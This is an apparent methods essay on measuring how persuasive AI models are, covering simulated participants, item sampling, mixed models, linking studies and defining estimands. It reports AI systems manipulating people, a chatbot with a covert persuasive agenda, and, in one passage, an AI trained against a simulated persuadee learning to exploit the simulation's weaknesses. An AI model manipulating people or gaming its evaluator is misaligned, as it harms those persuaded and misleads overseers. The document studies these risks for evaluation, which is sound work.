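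The stand-ins changed their answers much more than real people did. Scores on a sustainable consumption questionnaire, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, rose by about 1.7 points for real participants, 13.9 for simulated participants based on real profiles, and 24.6 for synthetic ones. Using real profiles therefore brought the results closer to the human ones, but the simulated effect was still about eight times too large. The simulated participants also reported using much less single-use plastic than before, although they had only had a short chat since the first questionnaire, while the real participants reported almost no change.

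If stand-ins exaggerated every effect equally, researchers could still use them to find the best message. The study compared four strategies, such as appealing to moral values or asking people to imagine their future selves. For some outcomes, strategies that did better with synthetic participants tended to do worse with real ones, with correlations around −0.9. These correlations rest on only four strategies, and real people responded so little to any of them that the ranking among real participants may be mostly noise. The results don't support using synthetic participants to choose a strategy, though they also don't show that synthetic participants reliably reverse the order.

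The researchers used 15,000 interactions with synthetic participants to choose the four strategies from a longer list. Most of these then had no detectable advantage with real people.

### What a simulation would have to match

Newer models can reproduce people's average opinion under some conditions. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant individually. For five of the six, the average final opinion did not differ significantly from the real participants' average.

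An accurate average can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5 Mini came closest to the human average, within about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, but missed individual people's final opinions by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result of the six.

The models also had to be given each person's real starting opinion. When they inferred it from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six produced final opinions that differed significantly from the real ones. Removing the demographics and personality traits while keeping the real starting opinion made no consistent difference. An evaluator who writes detailed personas without real starting opinions therefore leaves out the information that mattered most in this study.

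A simulation should also reproduce the spread of human responses, because one with the right average could still miss a small group of people who are strongly affected. The models tested by Pohl and colleagues changed their opinions more often than people did, but by more uniform amounts. Similarly, *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated survey answers about trust in health care clustered more tightly around the middle than real ones.

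To detect a simulation that pulls everyone's scores towards the middle, researchers can check whether its errors depend on the human answers, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does. The predictions will be too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high scores. Noise in the human answers produces some of the same pattern, so researchers need to know how consistently people answer before they attribute the pattern to the simulation.

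If evaluators want to use simulations to estimate item resistance, the simulations also have to put items in the same order as people do. Pohl and colleagues had people and models rank the comments they had read by how convincing they were, and found practically no correlation between the two sets of rankings. But people disagreed so much with one another that there was hardly a common order to predict. A better test would use items on which the average effect on people clearly differs.

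Moderators are the hardest part to check, because estimating them requires large human samples. Pohl and colleagues found that agreeableness had no noticeable effect on how their participants' opinions changed, but it did in the simulations by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that conservatism was more strongly linked to opposition to price regulation in simulated people than in real people. Such errors could lead researchers to overlook a vulnerable group or identify one that doesn't exist.

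Predicting how individuals will respond is even harder. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how far 1,035 people had shifted their beliefs in real conversations with an AI. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 10% to 25% of the variation. Some models systematically overestimated the shifts and others underestimated them.

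Researchers would have to run all these checks on persuaders and items that they hadn't used to build the simulation. Even then, the results might not hold for a new AI that persuades people in a different way. The risk is greatest if developers train an AI against a simulated persuadee, because the AI could learn to exploit the simulation's weaknesses, such as giving in to a repeated slogan. The AI's score would then rise even if it became no better at persuading people.

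## Designs that separate the sources of variation and link studies

Simulations are a poor guide to how much real people and items differ. Experiments on people can measure these differences, but only if researchers plan carefully who discusses which items with which persuader.

Random assignment gives a fair comparison of persuaders within one study. If a study randomly assigns people to one of two AIs, and both AIs argue about the same items, neither gets more persuadable people or easier items except by chance. But the scores apply only to those people and items. If one AI argues better about taxes and the other about health, a different set of items could reverse their ranking.

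### Items are a sample too

Psychologists usually treat their participants as a sample and calculate a result's uncertainty from the variation between them, so that the result also applies to other people who might have taken part. They have often ignored the variation between items, such as words, faces or policy issues. The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this habit in language research in 1973. Wolsiefer, citing Clark in a paper on tests of implicit attitudes, explains that results calculated this way extend to new participants only if researchers reuse exactly the same items.

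Ignoring item variation can produce many false discoveries. Suppose two AIs are equally persuasive on average across all political issues, but the difference between them varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 3 points. A very large study tests both on ten issues and reports a standard error of 0.3 points, based only on variation between people. Because the ten issues will favour one AI or the other by chance, the study has about a 55% chance of finding a "significant" difference, instead of the intended 5%. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found similar inflation in simulated language experiments, where the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

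*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends mixed models with random effects for both people and items, and illustrates them with data from well-known experiments. In a later review, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, worked out how precise different designs are. When every person and every item appears both with and without persuasion, the uncertainty of the average effect is approximately

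variance of the average effect = variance between people / number of people + variance between items / number of items + residual variance / number of conversations

The standard error is the square root of this. "Variance between people" and "variance between items" are how much the treatment effect varies from person to person and from item to item. The residual variance is the noise in individual conversations, for example from careless answers. If half the conversations are controls, the residual variance is four times the noise variance of a single rating, because the effect is the difference between the means of two halves of the data.

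If effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points, ten issues leave a standard error of at least 3/√10, or 0.95 points, however many people take part. With 100 issues, the limit is 0.3 points. Here are some examples, assuming that effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, that a single rating has 12 points of noise, and that each person has two persuasive and two control conversations:

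| People | Issues | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.04 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.96 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.79 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.52 points |

Ten times as many people barely improve the estimate, while ten times as many issues halve the standard error without a single extra participant.

A study with too few issues can miss a real effect however many participants it recruits. If one AI is truly 2 points more persuasive than another on average, and the difference varies between issues by 3 points, a study with ten issues would detect that average difference less than half the time, even with a million participants. Judd and colleagues write that many researchers assume a study will eventually detect any real effect if they recruit enough people. Adding to the smaller sample usually helps most, and studies usually have fewer items (here, issues)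 than participants. In one set of studies on judging deception that Judd and colleagues cite, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 people for them to judge.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy proposals. With a rough allowance for noise, we estimate from this range that the true lead varies between proposals with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The standard error of the average lead for British policy proposals in general is then at least 0.6 points. The AI would still be clearly ahead, but the size of its lead is less certain than it would seem from an analysis of those ten proposals alone.

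The formula assumes that researchers drew the items at random from a larger set, which they rarely do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* started with ten positions from opinion polls, chosen to cover different policy areas, balance left and right, and avoid very popular or unpopular proposals. For later conversations, the researchers collected 611 topics from a polling company's website and used GPT-4o to filter them down to 384. GPT-4o also wrote 360 positions, covering six subtopics in each of 15 policy areas. After a manual check, 697 positions remained. The written procedure shows what kind of issue the results cover, although these positions aren't a random sample of political questions either, since no complete list of those exists. With 697 issues, the limit on the standard error in our example would be only 0.11 points.

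The persuaders in a study can also be a sample from a larger category. Wells (1999) argues that researchers need several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ. A study of whether AI in general is more persuasive than people in general therefore needs several AIs and many people, although a study of GPT-5 needs only that model.

Treating items as fixed is sometimes appropriate. A government that wants to know whether a chatbot could sway a referendum cares about one question, so variation between questions is irrelevant. A developer comparing two versions of its model on the same safety test can also treat the items as fixed if it draws conclusions only about that test. With just three or four items, researchers have little choice, because they can't estimate the variation between items with any precision.

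### A workable design

Suppose researchers want to know how persuasive an AI is on political issues in general, and how much its persuasiveness varies across people and issues. They could use 60 issues and 1,200 people, each of whom has three persuasive conversations and three control conversations.

Researchers should first *norm* the issues, which means measuring how people respond to them without a persuader. Jones and colleagues did this with 90 students who were not in the main experiments. The students' average confidence was 64%, and for half of the 30 questions, between 38% and 58% of the students chose the right answer. For political issues, existing opinion polls can provide some of this information.

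Norming questions on separate people matters because extreme results are partly luck. With 90 people, the share who answer a question correctly has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the questions that look hardest are probably a bit easier than they seem. If researchers chose questions based on their own participants' answers, some answers would move back towards the average afterwards, and the researchers could mistake that shift for persuasion.

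Norming how resistant each issue is to persuasion would take far more participants than norming people's starting views. With 12 points of noise per rating, estimating the effect on one issue with a standard error of 1 point takes about 290 people who talk to the persuader and 290 controls, or about 35,000 people for 60 issues. It makes more sense to norm only starting views and estimate resistance from the main experiment.

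Since nobody would discuss all 60 issues, the software gives each person six at random. About ten people then discuss both issues in any given pair. This overlap links all the people and issues, so researchers can use the statistical model to work out whether an issue had a low success rate because it is resistant or because it happened to get stubborn people. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, each person answered ten of 54 questions, so about 11 of the people who talked to Claude answered both questions in any given pair.

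A study can also cover more items by giving different people different ones. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people each respond to 15 items. If everyone gets the same items, the study covers 15. Splitting the people into three groups with separate items raises this to 45, and giving each person their own items raises it to 450. The last option estimates the average effect most precisely, but it can't distinguish a resistant item from a resistant person because only one person sees each item. The three-group design can distinguish them within each group, but comparisons between groups rely on random assignment having made the people similar.

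The software should also randomly choose which three of a person's issues are controls, so that each issue is a control for some people and a target for others. For a control issue, the person chats with the AI about something neutral and then rates the issue again. The issues should be unrelated enough that persuading someone about one doesn't affect their views on another. An argument for higher income tax might also change views on a wealth tax, which would make the AI's effect look too small if the wealth tax were a control.

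If the AI always argues in favour, people who tend to give higher ratings the second time will look susceptible. Randomising which side it argues for prevents this. With human persuaders, randomisation means that some must defend positions they don't hold, which might put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human persuaders succeeded in 48% of final conversations when they argued against their own initial answer and 50% when they argued for it, so there was no clear disadvantage overall.

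Finally, researchers can fit the mixed model with separate terms for changeability and susceptibility. The model pulls each issue's estimate towards the average, as it does for people, which statisticians call *partial pooling*:

estimate for an issue = average effect + w × (issue's measured effect − average effect)

where w is the variance between issues divided by the sum of that variance and the issue's squared standard error. In our example, each issue has about 60 persuaded people and 60 controls, for a standard error of about 2.2 points, so w is about 0.65. If the average effect is 13 points and the measured effect on one issue is 19, the model's estimate for that issue is about 17.

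Under the same assumptions, this study would estimate the average effect with a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the true standard deviation of susceptibility across people is 6 points, the study's estimate of it would usually fall between 5 and 7. But three conversations of each type per person aren't enough to identify who is susceptible, because each person's measured effect would have a standard error of about 10 points.

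### Carry-over between conversations

The main drawback of having several conversations per person is *carry-over*, when one conversation affects the next. Judd and colleagues assume no carry-over in their models. They recommend having each person take part in all conditions where possible, because this makes the comparison more precise, but warn that people may also start to guess the study's purpose.

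In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 percentage points on the first question but by an average of 7.6 points over all ten. A study with one question per person might therefore have reported a much larger advantage for the same AI.

Claude became less persuasive mainly when it argued for the wrong answer. Its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question in those cases, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when it argued for the right answer. DeepSeek v3 showed a similar pattern, but human persuaders showed no decline in either case.

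One explanation is that people caught the AI being wrong. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For human persuaders, the same figures were 59.1% and 60.0%, which suggests that the drop for Claude isn't explained solely by the fact that people who hold out probably know more. People may also have tired of the AI's style. Another language model counted 5.3 instances of repetitive phrasing and rhetorical devices per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans.

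Telling people the right answers makes carry-over much stronger. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI's track record had a large effect on people who learned the answers but no clear effect on the rest. In the second experiment, nobody learned the answers, and the AI's success rate didn't change systematically over the first four conversations. Participants rated the AI that was always right as making fewer mistakes than the others, but they didn't act on this in the final conversation.

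Researchers who want to measure susceptibility should withhold the correct answers until the end of the study. This won't remove carry-over entirely, since people can notice some mistakes by themselves. It also doesn't suit some studies, such as those of how people respond to a medical chatbot whose advice they can check, because the learning is part of what the researchers want to measure.

The AI can also change during a study. Jones and colleagues kept all five of a person's conversations in the AI's memory so it could refer back to them. The share of conversations in which it gave up its position rose from 0.8% in the first to 9.0% in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that language models may follow instructions less well as a conversation gets longer, although the harder final questions in the third experiment also contributed. Clearing the AI's memory before each conversation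 prevents earlier ones from affecting its behavior.

Randomising the order of the issues stops carry-over from earlier conversations from making some issues look more resistant than others, but it doesn't remove carry-over from the average effect. Researchers can check for this by separately analysing each participant's first conversation, which has no earlier conversation to influence it. This estimate will be less precise, but if it differs a lot from the estimate for later conversations, the overall average reflects people's practice with the AI.

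### Linking one study to another

Two studies of different AIs usually have different participants and items as well. What researchers can compare depends on what the studies share:

| The studies share | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| Some items | Nothing with certainty, because the people and the AI both differ |
| A reference persuader | The other persuaders, by how far each is ahead of or behind the reference |
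| Some items and a reference persuader | Persuaders, people and items |

A *reference persuader* is one that both studies test under the same conditions. Suppose that on the shared items, with the same baseline, it succeeds 62% of the time in the first study and 43% in the second. The second study's participants are therefore harder to persuade, by 0.8 in log-odds. A new AI succeeds 60% of the time on those items in the second study. Adding 0.8 to its log-odds gives an expected success rate of 77% with the first study's participants. The new AI is therefore much more persuasive than the reference persuader, even though its 60% in the second study is slightly below the reference persuader's 62% in the first.

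This only works if a persuader's advantage in log-odds is the same across people and items. Researchers can check that by comparing the advantage across the shared items. If it varies a lot, they need many shared items and should expect more uncertainty when they apply the result elsewhere.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in all three of its studies. The model shifted attitudes by 8.6 points in the third study and by about 10.1 in the first, a figure calculated from its published advantage over a written message. The difference could come from the issues, the participants or chance. Comparing a new AI's result in the third study with GPT-4o's result in the first would underestimate the new AI relative to GPT-4o by about 1.5 points. Comparing both within the third study avoids this.

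Commercial models make poor reference persuaders because companies withdraw them. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 between their third and fourth experiments for this reason. A model with downloadable weights would be safer, if researchers keep the instructions and settings the same. A fixed written message would be simpler, but people respond differently to messages than to conversations, so it would link studies less well.

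Shared items can also go out of date. A forecasting question becomes useless once people know the outcome, and a scandal or an election can change how hard it is to argue for a policy. Researchers should therefore share many items so that they can notice when a few have changed.

### Items that work differently across groups

Linking also fails if an item is harder for one group than for another equally susceptible group. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning*. For example, it might be much harder to persuade farmers than city dwellers to support cutting farm subsidies, even if both groups are equally easy to persuade about everything else.

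To test whether a group is more or less persuadable on one item than its general susceptibility predicts, researchers estimate each person's susceptibility from the other items and add a group-by-item term to the model. In a persuasion study, this term has to apply to the treatment effect. Otherwise, if farmers change their answers about subsidies more often than other people even when nobody is trying to persuade them, the model could mistake this for a difference in resistance to persuasion.

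The test needs *anchor items*, which researchers assume work the same way in both groups. If every item were equally harder for farmers, the data would look the same as if farmers were less susceptible. With only one shared item, researchers can't tell these explanations apart. In Google DeepMind's three-country study, Indian participants discussed Indian policies, so the policy experiments offer little basis for linking India to the other two countries.

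These tests need large samples. With 60 treated people and 60 controls from each group on an item, a study could reliably detect a difference between groups in the treatment effect only if it were about 1.4 in log-odds or larger, equivalent to the gap between success rates of 33% and 67%. Testing 60 items at the usual 5% level would also produce about three false alarms if every item worked the same way across groups. Looking for patterns, such as all the farming items being harder for farmers, is therefore better than dropping every item that fails a test.

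### Why averaging published results isn't enough

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They put different outcomes on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between AI and human persuaders divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. They found no clear difference, with an average g of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

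But the studies disagreed, and sampling error would explain only about 24% of the variation between their results (I² = 76%). I² doesn't measure how large the differences are, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The true effect in a new study could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.3. If ratings have a standard deviation of 27 points on a 100-point scale, that range is from about 6 points in favour of humans to 7 in favour of AI.

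Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the type of conversation and the topic explained the variation between studies. None made a significant difference when tested alone. Together, they explained 82% of the variation, but the analysis had to estimate six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. The estimated effect of the AI model was unstable. Relative to humans, GPT-3 models looked slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 models when the researchers compared only the models, but significantly more persuasive once they accounted for conversation type and topic.

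The 12 comparisons are also badly linked. All five with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all three with Claude used conversations. Only the GPT-4 studies included both, but their conversations were about politics and their single messages were about health. With so little overlap, the estimated effect of any one factor, such as the model, depends heavily on assumptions about the others. More comparisons with the same combinations of factors would make the estimates more precise but no less dependent on those assumptions.

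Converting effects to Hedges' g doesn't make the outcomes comparable. Some studies measured changes in policy views, one measured quiz answers, and another asked people how persuasive a message seemed. The conversion also depends on who took part. A 3-point lead gives a g of 0.15 if the standard deviation of the ratings is 20, but 0.10 if it is 30.

Most importantly, the average describes the particular mixture of people, items and AIs that the seven studies used. The literature search ended in May 2025 and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so we can infer little from the average about current AIs, which have since outperformed elite debaters.

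Researchers could learn more by combining the original responses from different studies, with a label for each person, item and persuader. Several teams already publish such data. But a combined analysis also needs the studies to overlap, and a study of physics questions shares no items with a study of tax proposals. New studies could create this overlap with little extra work. The 697 political positions from the Levers study are public, so another team could include a few dozen of them alongside its own issues and test one openly available model as a reference.

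## Which quantities a study should define and report

Two studies can use the same issues and the same reference persuader but aim to measure different things. One might estimate how far the average volunteer's rating moves right after a chat, and the other how many voters an AI would win over by election day. Both teams could call their result the AI's persuasive effect. In statistics, the exact quantity a study aims to estimate is its *estimand*.

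### The parts of an estimand

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that researchers should define the quantity they want to estimate without referring to a statistical model. The first step is to state a *theoretical estimand*, which is what the researchers want to know and about whom. An example is the average difference, across all British adults and all current policy proposals, between a person's support for a proposal after a ten-minute conversation with an AI and their support without the conversation.

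Nobody can observe that, so researchers link it to an *empirical estimand*, which involves only data they could collect. Here it could be the difference in average ratings on ten proposals between panel members who talked to the AI and those who didn't. Researchers should state the assumptions behind this link, such as that panel members respond like other adults, perhaps after reweighting.

Researchers who don't choose which quantity to report may end up reporting their software's default. For example, a logistic model with a term for each person most directly gives the chance of persuading the average person, which can differ from the share of the population persuaded. A researcher who wanted that share could publish the wrong number even if the calculation was correct.

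Drug regulators have a similar framework. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is its edition of a 2019 international guideline. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* (Zeng, 2026) lists the five things researchers should specify under this guideline: the treatments, the outcome variable, the target population, the summary measure and the *intercurrent events*. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist, as when a patient stops taking the drug.

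A persuasion study also has to specify its items. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* selected 60 British policy issues because an earlier study had found a lot of persuasion on them. That makes sense for testing a safeguard such as a warning, which can only reduce persuasion that occurs. But the average effect on those issues would overstate how persuasive the chatbot is on British policy in general.

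The treatment in a persuasion study includes the AI's instructions and what participants know about them. In the same experiment, some people first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by at least 2 points according to the partially pooled estimates. A report of a model's effect is therefore incomplete unless it states whether participants knew the model was meant to persuade them.

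Vague targets are common in other fields too. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) looked at 90 medical papers from 2021 that appeared to test a prediction model on outside data. Only 56% specified the kind of transfer they were testing, for example to another hospital or a later period. 26% were vague, and the rest only discussed such a test as future work.

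### Refusals and dropout

An AI may refuse to argue for a position, and a persuadee may walk away halfway through. Suppose 100 people are due to talk to an AI that refuses in 20 of the conversations. It wins over 40 of the other 80 people, and two of the 20 who got a refusal change their answer anyway. The success rate depends on how we treat the refusals:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Use everyone's final answer, whatever happened | 42% |
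| Count every refusal as a failure | 40% |
| Leave out conversations with a refusal | 50% |

The FDA guideline calls the first rule a treatment policy strategy and the second a composite variable strategy. Under what it calls a hypothetical strategy, a study would estimate what would have happened if the AI had never refused. The third rule gives the right estimate only if the AI would have been equally persuasive in the conversations it refused. If it would have persuaded only five of those 20 people, the rate without refusals would be 45%.

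Dementaviciute and colleagues found no common practice for handling refusals. Five of the seven academic studies whose tests they adapted didn't mention them. Counting refusals as failures and excluding them are both legitimate, but they define different estimands. Reporting the number of refusals lets readers see how far apart the two results could be.

Researchers face a similar choice about people who quit the conversation. They could use each person's last rating before quitting, if the person gave any during the conversation, or try to estimate the effect among people who would finish in either condition. These people are hard to identify because researchers see each person in only one condition, and simply comparing those who finished can bias the result.

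The FDA guideline distinguishes between stopping the treatment and leaving the study. A participant who closes the chat but answers the final question still provides a usable outcome, and researchers should specify how it counts when they define the estimand. If a participant leaves without answering, the outcome is missing and researchers have to address that in the analysis.

The same amount of missing data matters less when the effect is large. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, and 4.0% of participants left after assignment. If the dropout rate was the same in both groups, the effect would still be about 8 points even if nobody who left the AI group would have signed and everybody who left the control group would have.

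### Five quantities

The most common estimand is the average treatment effect:

population average effect = average effect over all people in the population and all items in the set

The *effect within a group* is the same average over the people in that group. Researchers should define the group by something they measured before the conversation. If they measure trust in AI afterwards, a persuasive AI may have created some of that trust, and the "trusting" group will then include people it had already persuaded.

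For a *new item*, the population average is the best single guess, but the uncertainty is much larger. An approximate 95% range is

average effect ± 2 × √(standard error² + standard deviation between items²)

Suppose an AI shifts attitudes by an estimated 13 points on average, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and its effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points. The true average is then probably between 12 and 14 points, but the effect on a new issue of the same kind could plausibly be from 7 to 19. Testing more issues would greatly narrow the range for the average but barely change the range for a new issue.

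Sometimes what matters is whether people cross a line, such as from opposing a policy to supporting it:

rise in the share past the threshold = share past it with persuasion − share past it without

How much a given attitude shift increases the share of supporters depends on where people start. Suppose opinions on two issues follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and an AI moves everyone up by 10 points. If average support is 45 out of 100, the share of supporters (people above 50) rises from 37% to 63%, a gain of 26 percentage points. If average support is 25, the share rises from 5% to 16%, a gain of 11 points.

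The last quantity is the chance that a person gives in *at least once* when an AI can keep trying. If someone gives in to each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, then after k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^k

For a population, we calculate this for each person and average the results. If people sometimes do what the persuader wants without persuasion, we also have to subtract the chance that they would have done so over the same period.

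Many experiments have a control group but only one conversation per person. Such data can determine some of these quantities and not others:

| Quantity | Is one conversation per person enough? |
|---|---|
| Population average effect | Yes, for people and items like those in the study |
| Effect within a group | Yes, if the group is large enough |
| Effect on a new item | Yes, as a range, if the study covers many items |
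| Rise in the share past a threshold | Yes |
| Share of people whom the AI pushed past the threshold | Only limits, because some people may have moved the other way |
| Chance of at least one success in several attempts | Only limits |

Estimating the effect on one particular person takes even more data. Medicine does this with N-of-1 trials, in which one patient alternates between periods with and without a treatment. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (2026) recommends deciding first whether the target is an individual effect or an average one. Such trials would be harder to run for persuasion than for a pill, because a person who remembers an argument may respond differently the next time.

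### Two populations with the same average

Imagine a scam that nobody falls for unless an AI talks them into it. In one population, everyone gives in to 10% of attempts. In another, a tenth of the people give in to 91% of attempts and the rest give in to 1%. The average success rate in the second population is also 10% (0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 1%).

A study with one conversation per person would get the same result in both populations, however many people took part. But the populations look very different when the AI can try again:

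| Independent attempts per person | Everyone equally susceptible | A susceptible tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% have given in at least once | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 14% |
| 20 | 88% | 26% |

After five attempts on each of 100 people, the AI has succeeded about 50 times in each population. In the first, the successes are spread over 41 people, most of whom gave in once. In the second, about 45 of the 50 successes come from the same ten people, who each gave in four or five times.

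For a given average success rate per attempt, differences between people can only lower the chance of at least one success. If the average is 10%, the chance after five attempts ranges from 41%, when everyone is equally susceptible, down to 10%, when a tenth of people always give in and the rest never do. A researcher with one conversation per person can therefore report a range of 10% to 41%, as long as each person's attempts are independent.

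A second conversation with each person makes the two populations much easier to tell apart. About 10 of 1,000 people in the first population would give in both times, compared with about 83 in the second. Two conversations still don't determine the exact figure for five attempts, because different mixtures of people can produce the same results over two. Researchers need more conversations per person or an assumption about the shape of the distribution of susceptibility to calculate that figure.

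Real attempts may not be independent either. People can learn from being fooled, as participants did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues when they found out the AI had been wrong. Someone who has turned down a pitch will probably turn it down again if the AI repeats it word for word. But persistence might wear people down, in which case even 41% could be too low.

### Matching the quantity to the use

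For an election, the useful quantity is the net change in votes, on the day people vote, among everyone a campaign tries to reach. In Chen and colleagues' framework, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. An average shift among people who finished a conversation covers only the second step. It can also include changes that don't affect votes, because a voter who goes from strong to mild opposition may still vote the same way. If the vote is a referendum on one question, the study should use that question as its only item. A regulator worried about future campaigns needs the range of effects expected for a new item.

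A study of fraud should report the repeated-attempt figure, since a criminal can try again and a single success may empty someone's bank account. It should also report how much money is lost. The two imaginary populations would need different protection. Where everyone is equally susceptible, only a measure that reaches everyone would prevent most of the losses. In the other population, protecting the most susceptible tenth would prevent 91% of the successful scams, if those people could be identified.

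A study meant to protect vulnerable people should report the effect within the vulnerable group, because a large effect there can barely change the population average. Suppose an AI shifts most people by 5 points but shifts a vulnerable 2% of the population by 10. The average is 5.1 points. A study of 5,000 people would include about 100 from the vulnerable group. With 12 points of noise per rating, the standard error of the group's effect would be 2.4 points, and the study would miss the difference between the group and everyone else about half the time. Researchers would have to recruit extra people from that group.

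Researchers also can't measure the most important outcome directly. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing such harm in an experiment would be unethical, so they used small losses of bonus money as an indicator. Their estimand is therefore the effect on low-stakes choices, and applying the result to decisions about someone's savings requires a further argument.

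Comparing models is simpler because researchers don't need an untreated group to measure how many points one AI is ahead of another. They can randomly assign people to the two AIs. They do need an untreated group to say that one AI is twice as persuasive as the other. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. That ranking is for political opinions, so a bank worried about fraud would need a different comparison.

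A developer might also want to know how often a model tries to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues call this propensity and treat it separately from success, because a manipulative attempt can be wrong even if it fails. In their policy experiments, the AI that used fewer manipulative tactics changed opponents' minds about as often as the one that used more, so reducing manipulative messages might do little to reduce a model's influence.

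### Why the outcome needs a name

Researchers can get very different numbers from the same conversations, depending on what they record. In *DeliberationBench*, people discussed policies with AIs that had no instruction to argue for a side. On questions about American politics, 44% of people said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

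The 0.94 is the average *size* of the changes, ignoring their direction. If half of the people moved up by a point and half moved down by a point, the average size would be 1 and the net shift zero. Careless answering also raises the average. Random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points in each rating would produce an average change of 0.94 even if nobody's opinion had moved. The control group is therefore essential, and the study found larger changes among people who discussed the policies than among people who chatted about travel.

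The difference between opinions and actions may matter even more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AIs tried to persuade them to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

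In the second experiment, the AIs made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition and increased support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

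Neither correlation is precise enough to rule out a moderate link. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 with eight strategies, and from about −0.5 to 0.5 with 15 combinations. Each combination in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so chance alone would move its signing rate by around 2 percentage points and make any real correlation look weaker.

The results for one strategy are more convincing. In the first experiment, an AI told to rely on facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second experiment, this strategy was again among the best at changing opinions but was the worst of the eight at getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that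 could combine all the strategies.

A developer who used opinion ratings to find the most dangerous instructions would therefore have picked the wrong ones for this behaviour, though all eight worked. The correlations compare versions of the AI, so we can't infer from them whether a person whose opinion shifted was more likely to sign.

The people whose opinions change also seem to differ from those who are moved to act. In an exploratory analysis, the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, and the effect on signing among people who did. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters' opinions had no room to rise, and concluded that it wasn't. If the pattern holds up, who is most susceptible depends on whether we mean changing their mind or getting them to act. A campaign could gain a lot by getting inactive supporters to act,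 and an opinion score would miss most of that gain.

### Why exposure needs a name

In the experiment that Kalla reports, eight weeks of *access* to a chatbot with a hidden agenda moved people by 1 percentage point, while a single open *conversation* entirely about the policy moved them by 21. The effect of access is the share of people exposed multiplied by the effect on those exposed, as with the advertisement for chatbot conversations.

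The 1-point effect could mean that the covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation but only about 5% of people encountered them, or that everyone encountered them and they were about a twentieth as effective. Someone deciding whether to worry about a company that secretly biases its chatbot can use the 1-point figure directly, provided that the company's customers use the chatbot like the people in the experiment did. Someone designing a debating chatbot would need the 21-point effect of the open conversation.

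Researchers could separate the two explanations by counting how many people raised the topic and comparing them with the people in the unmodified-chatbot group who also raised it. This comparison would be fair because the covert arguments can't have influenced whether someone first raised the topic. Restricting it to people who raised the topic often would be riskier, since an irritating argument might make some people avoid the subject afterwards.

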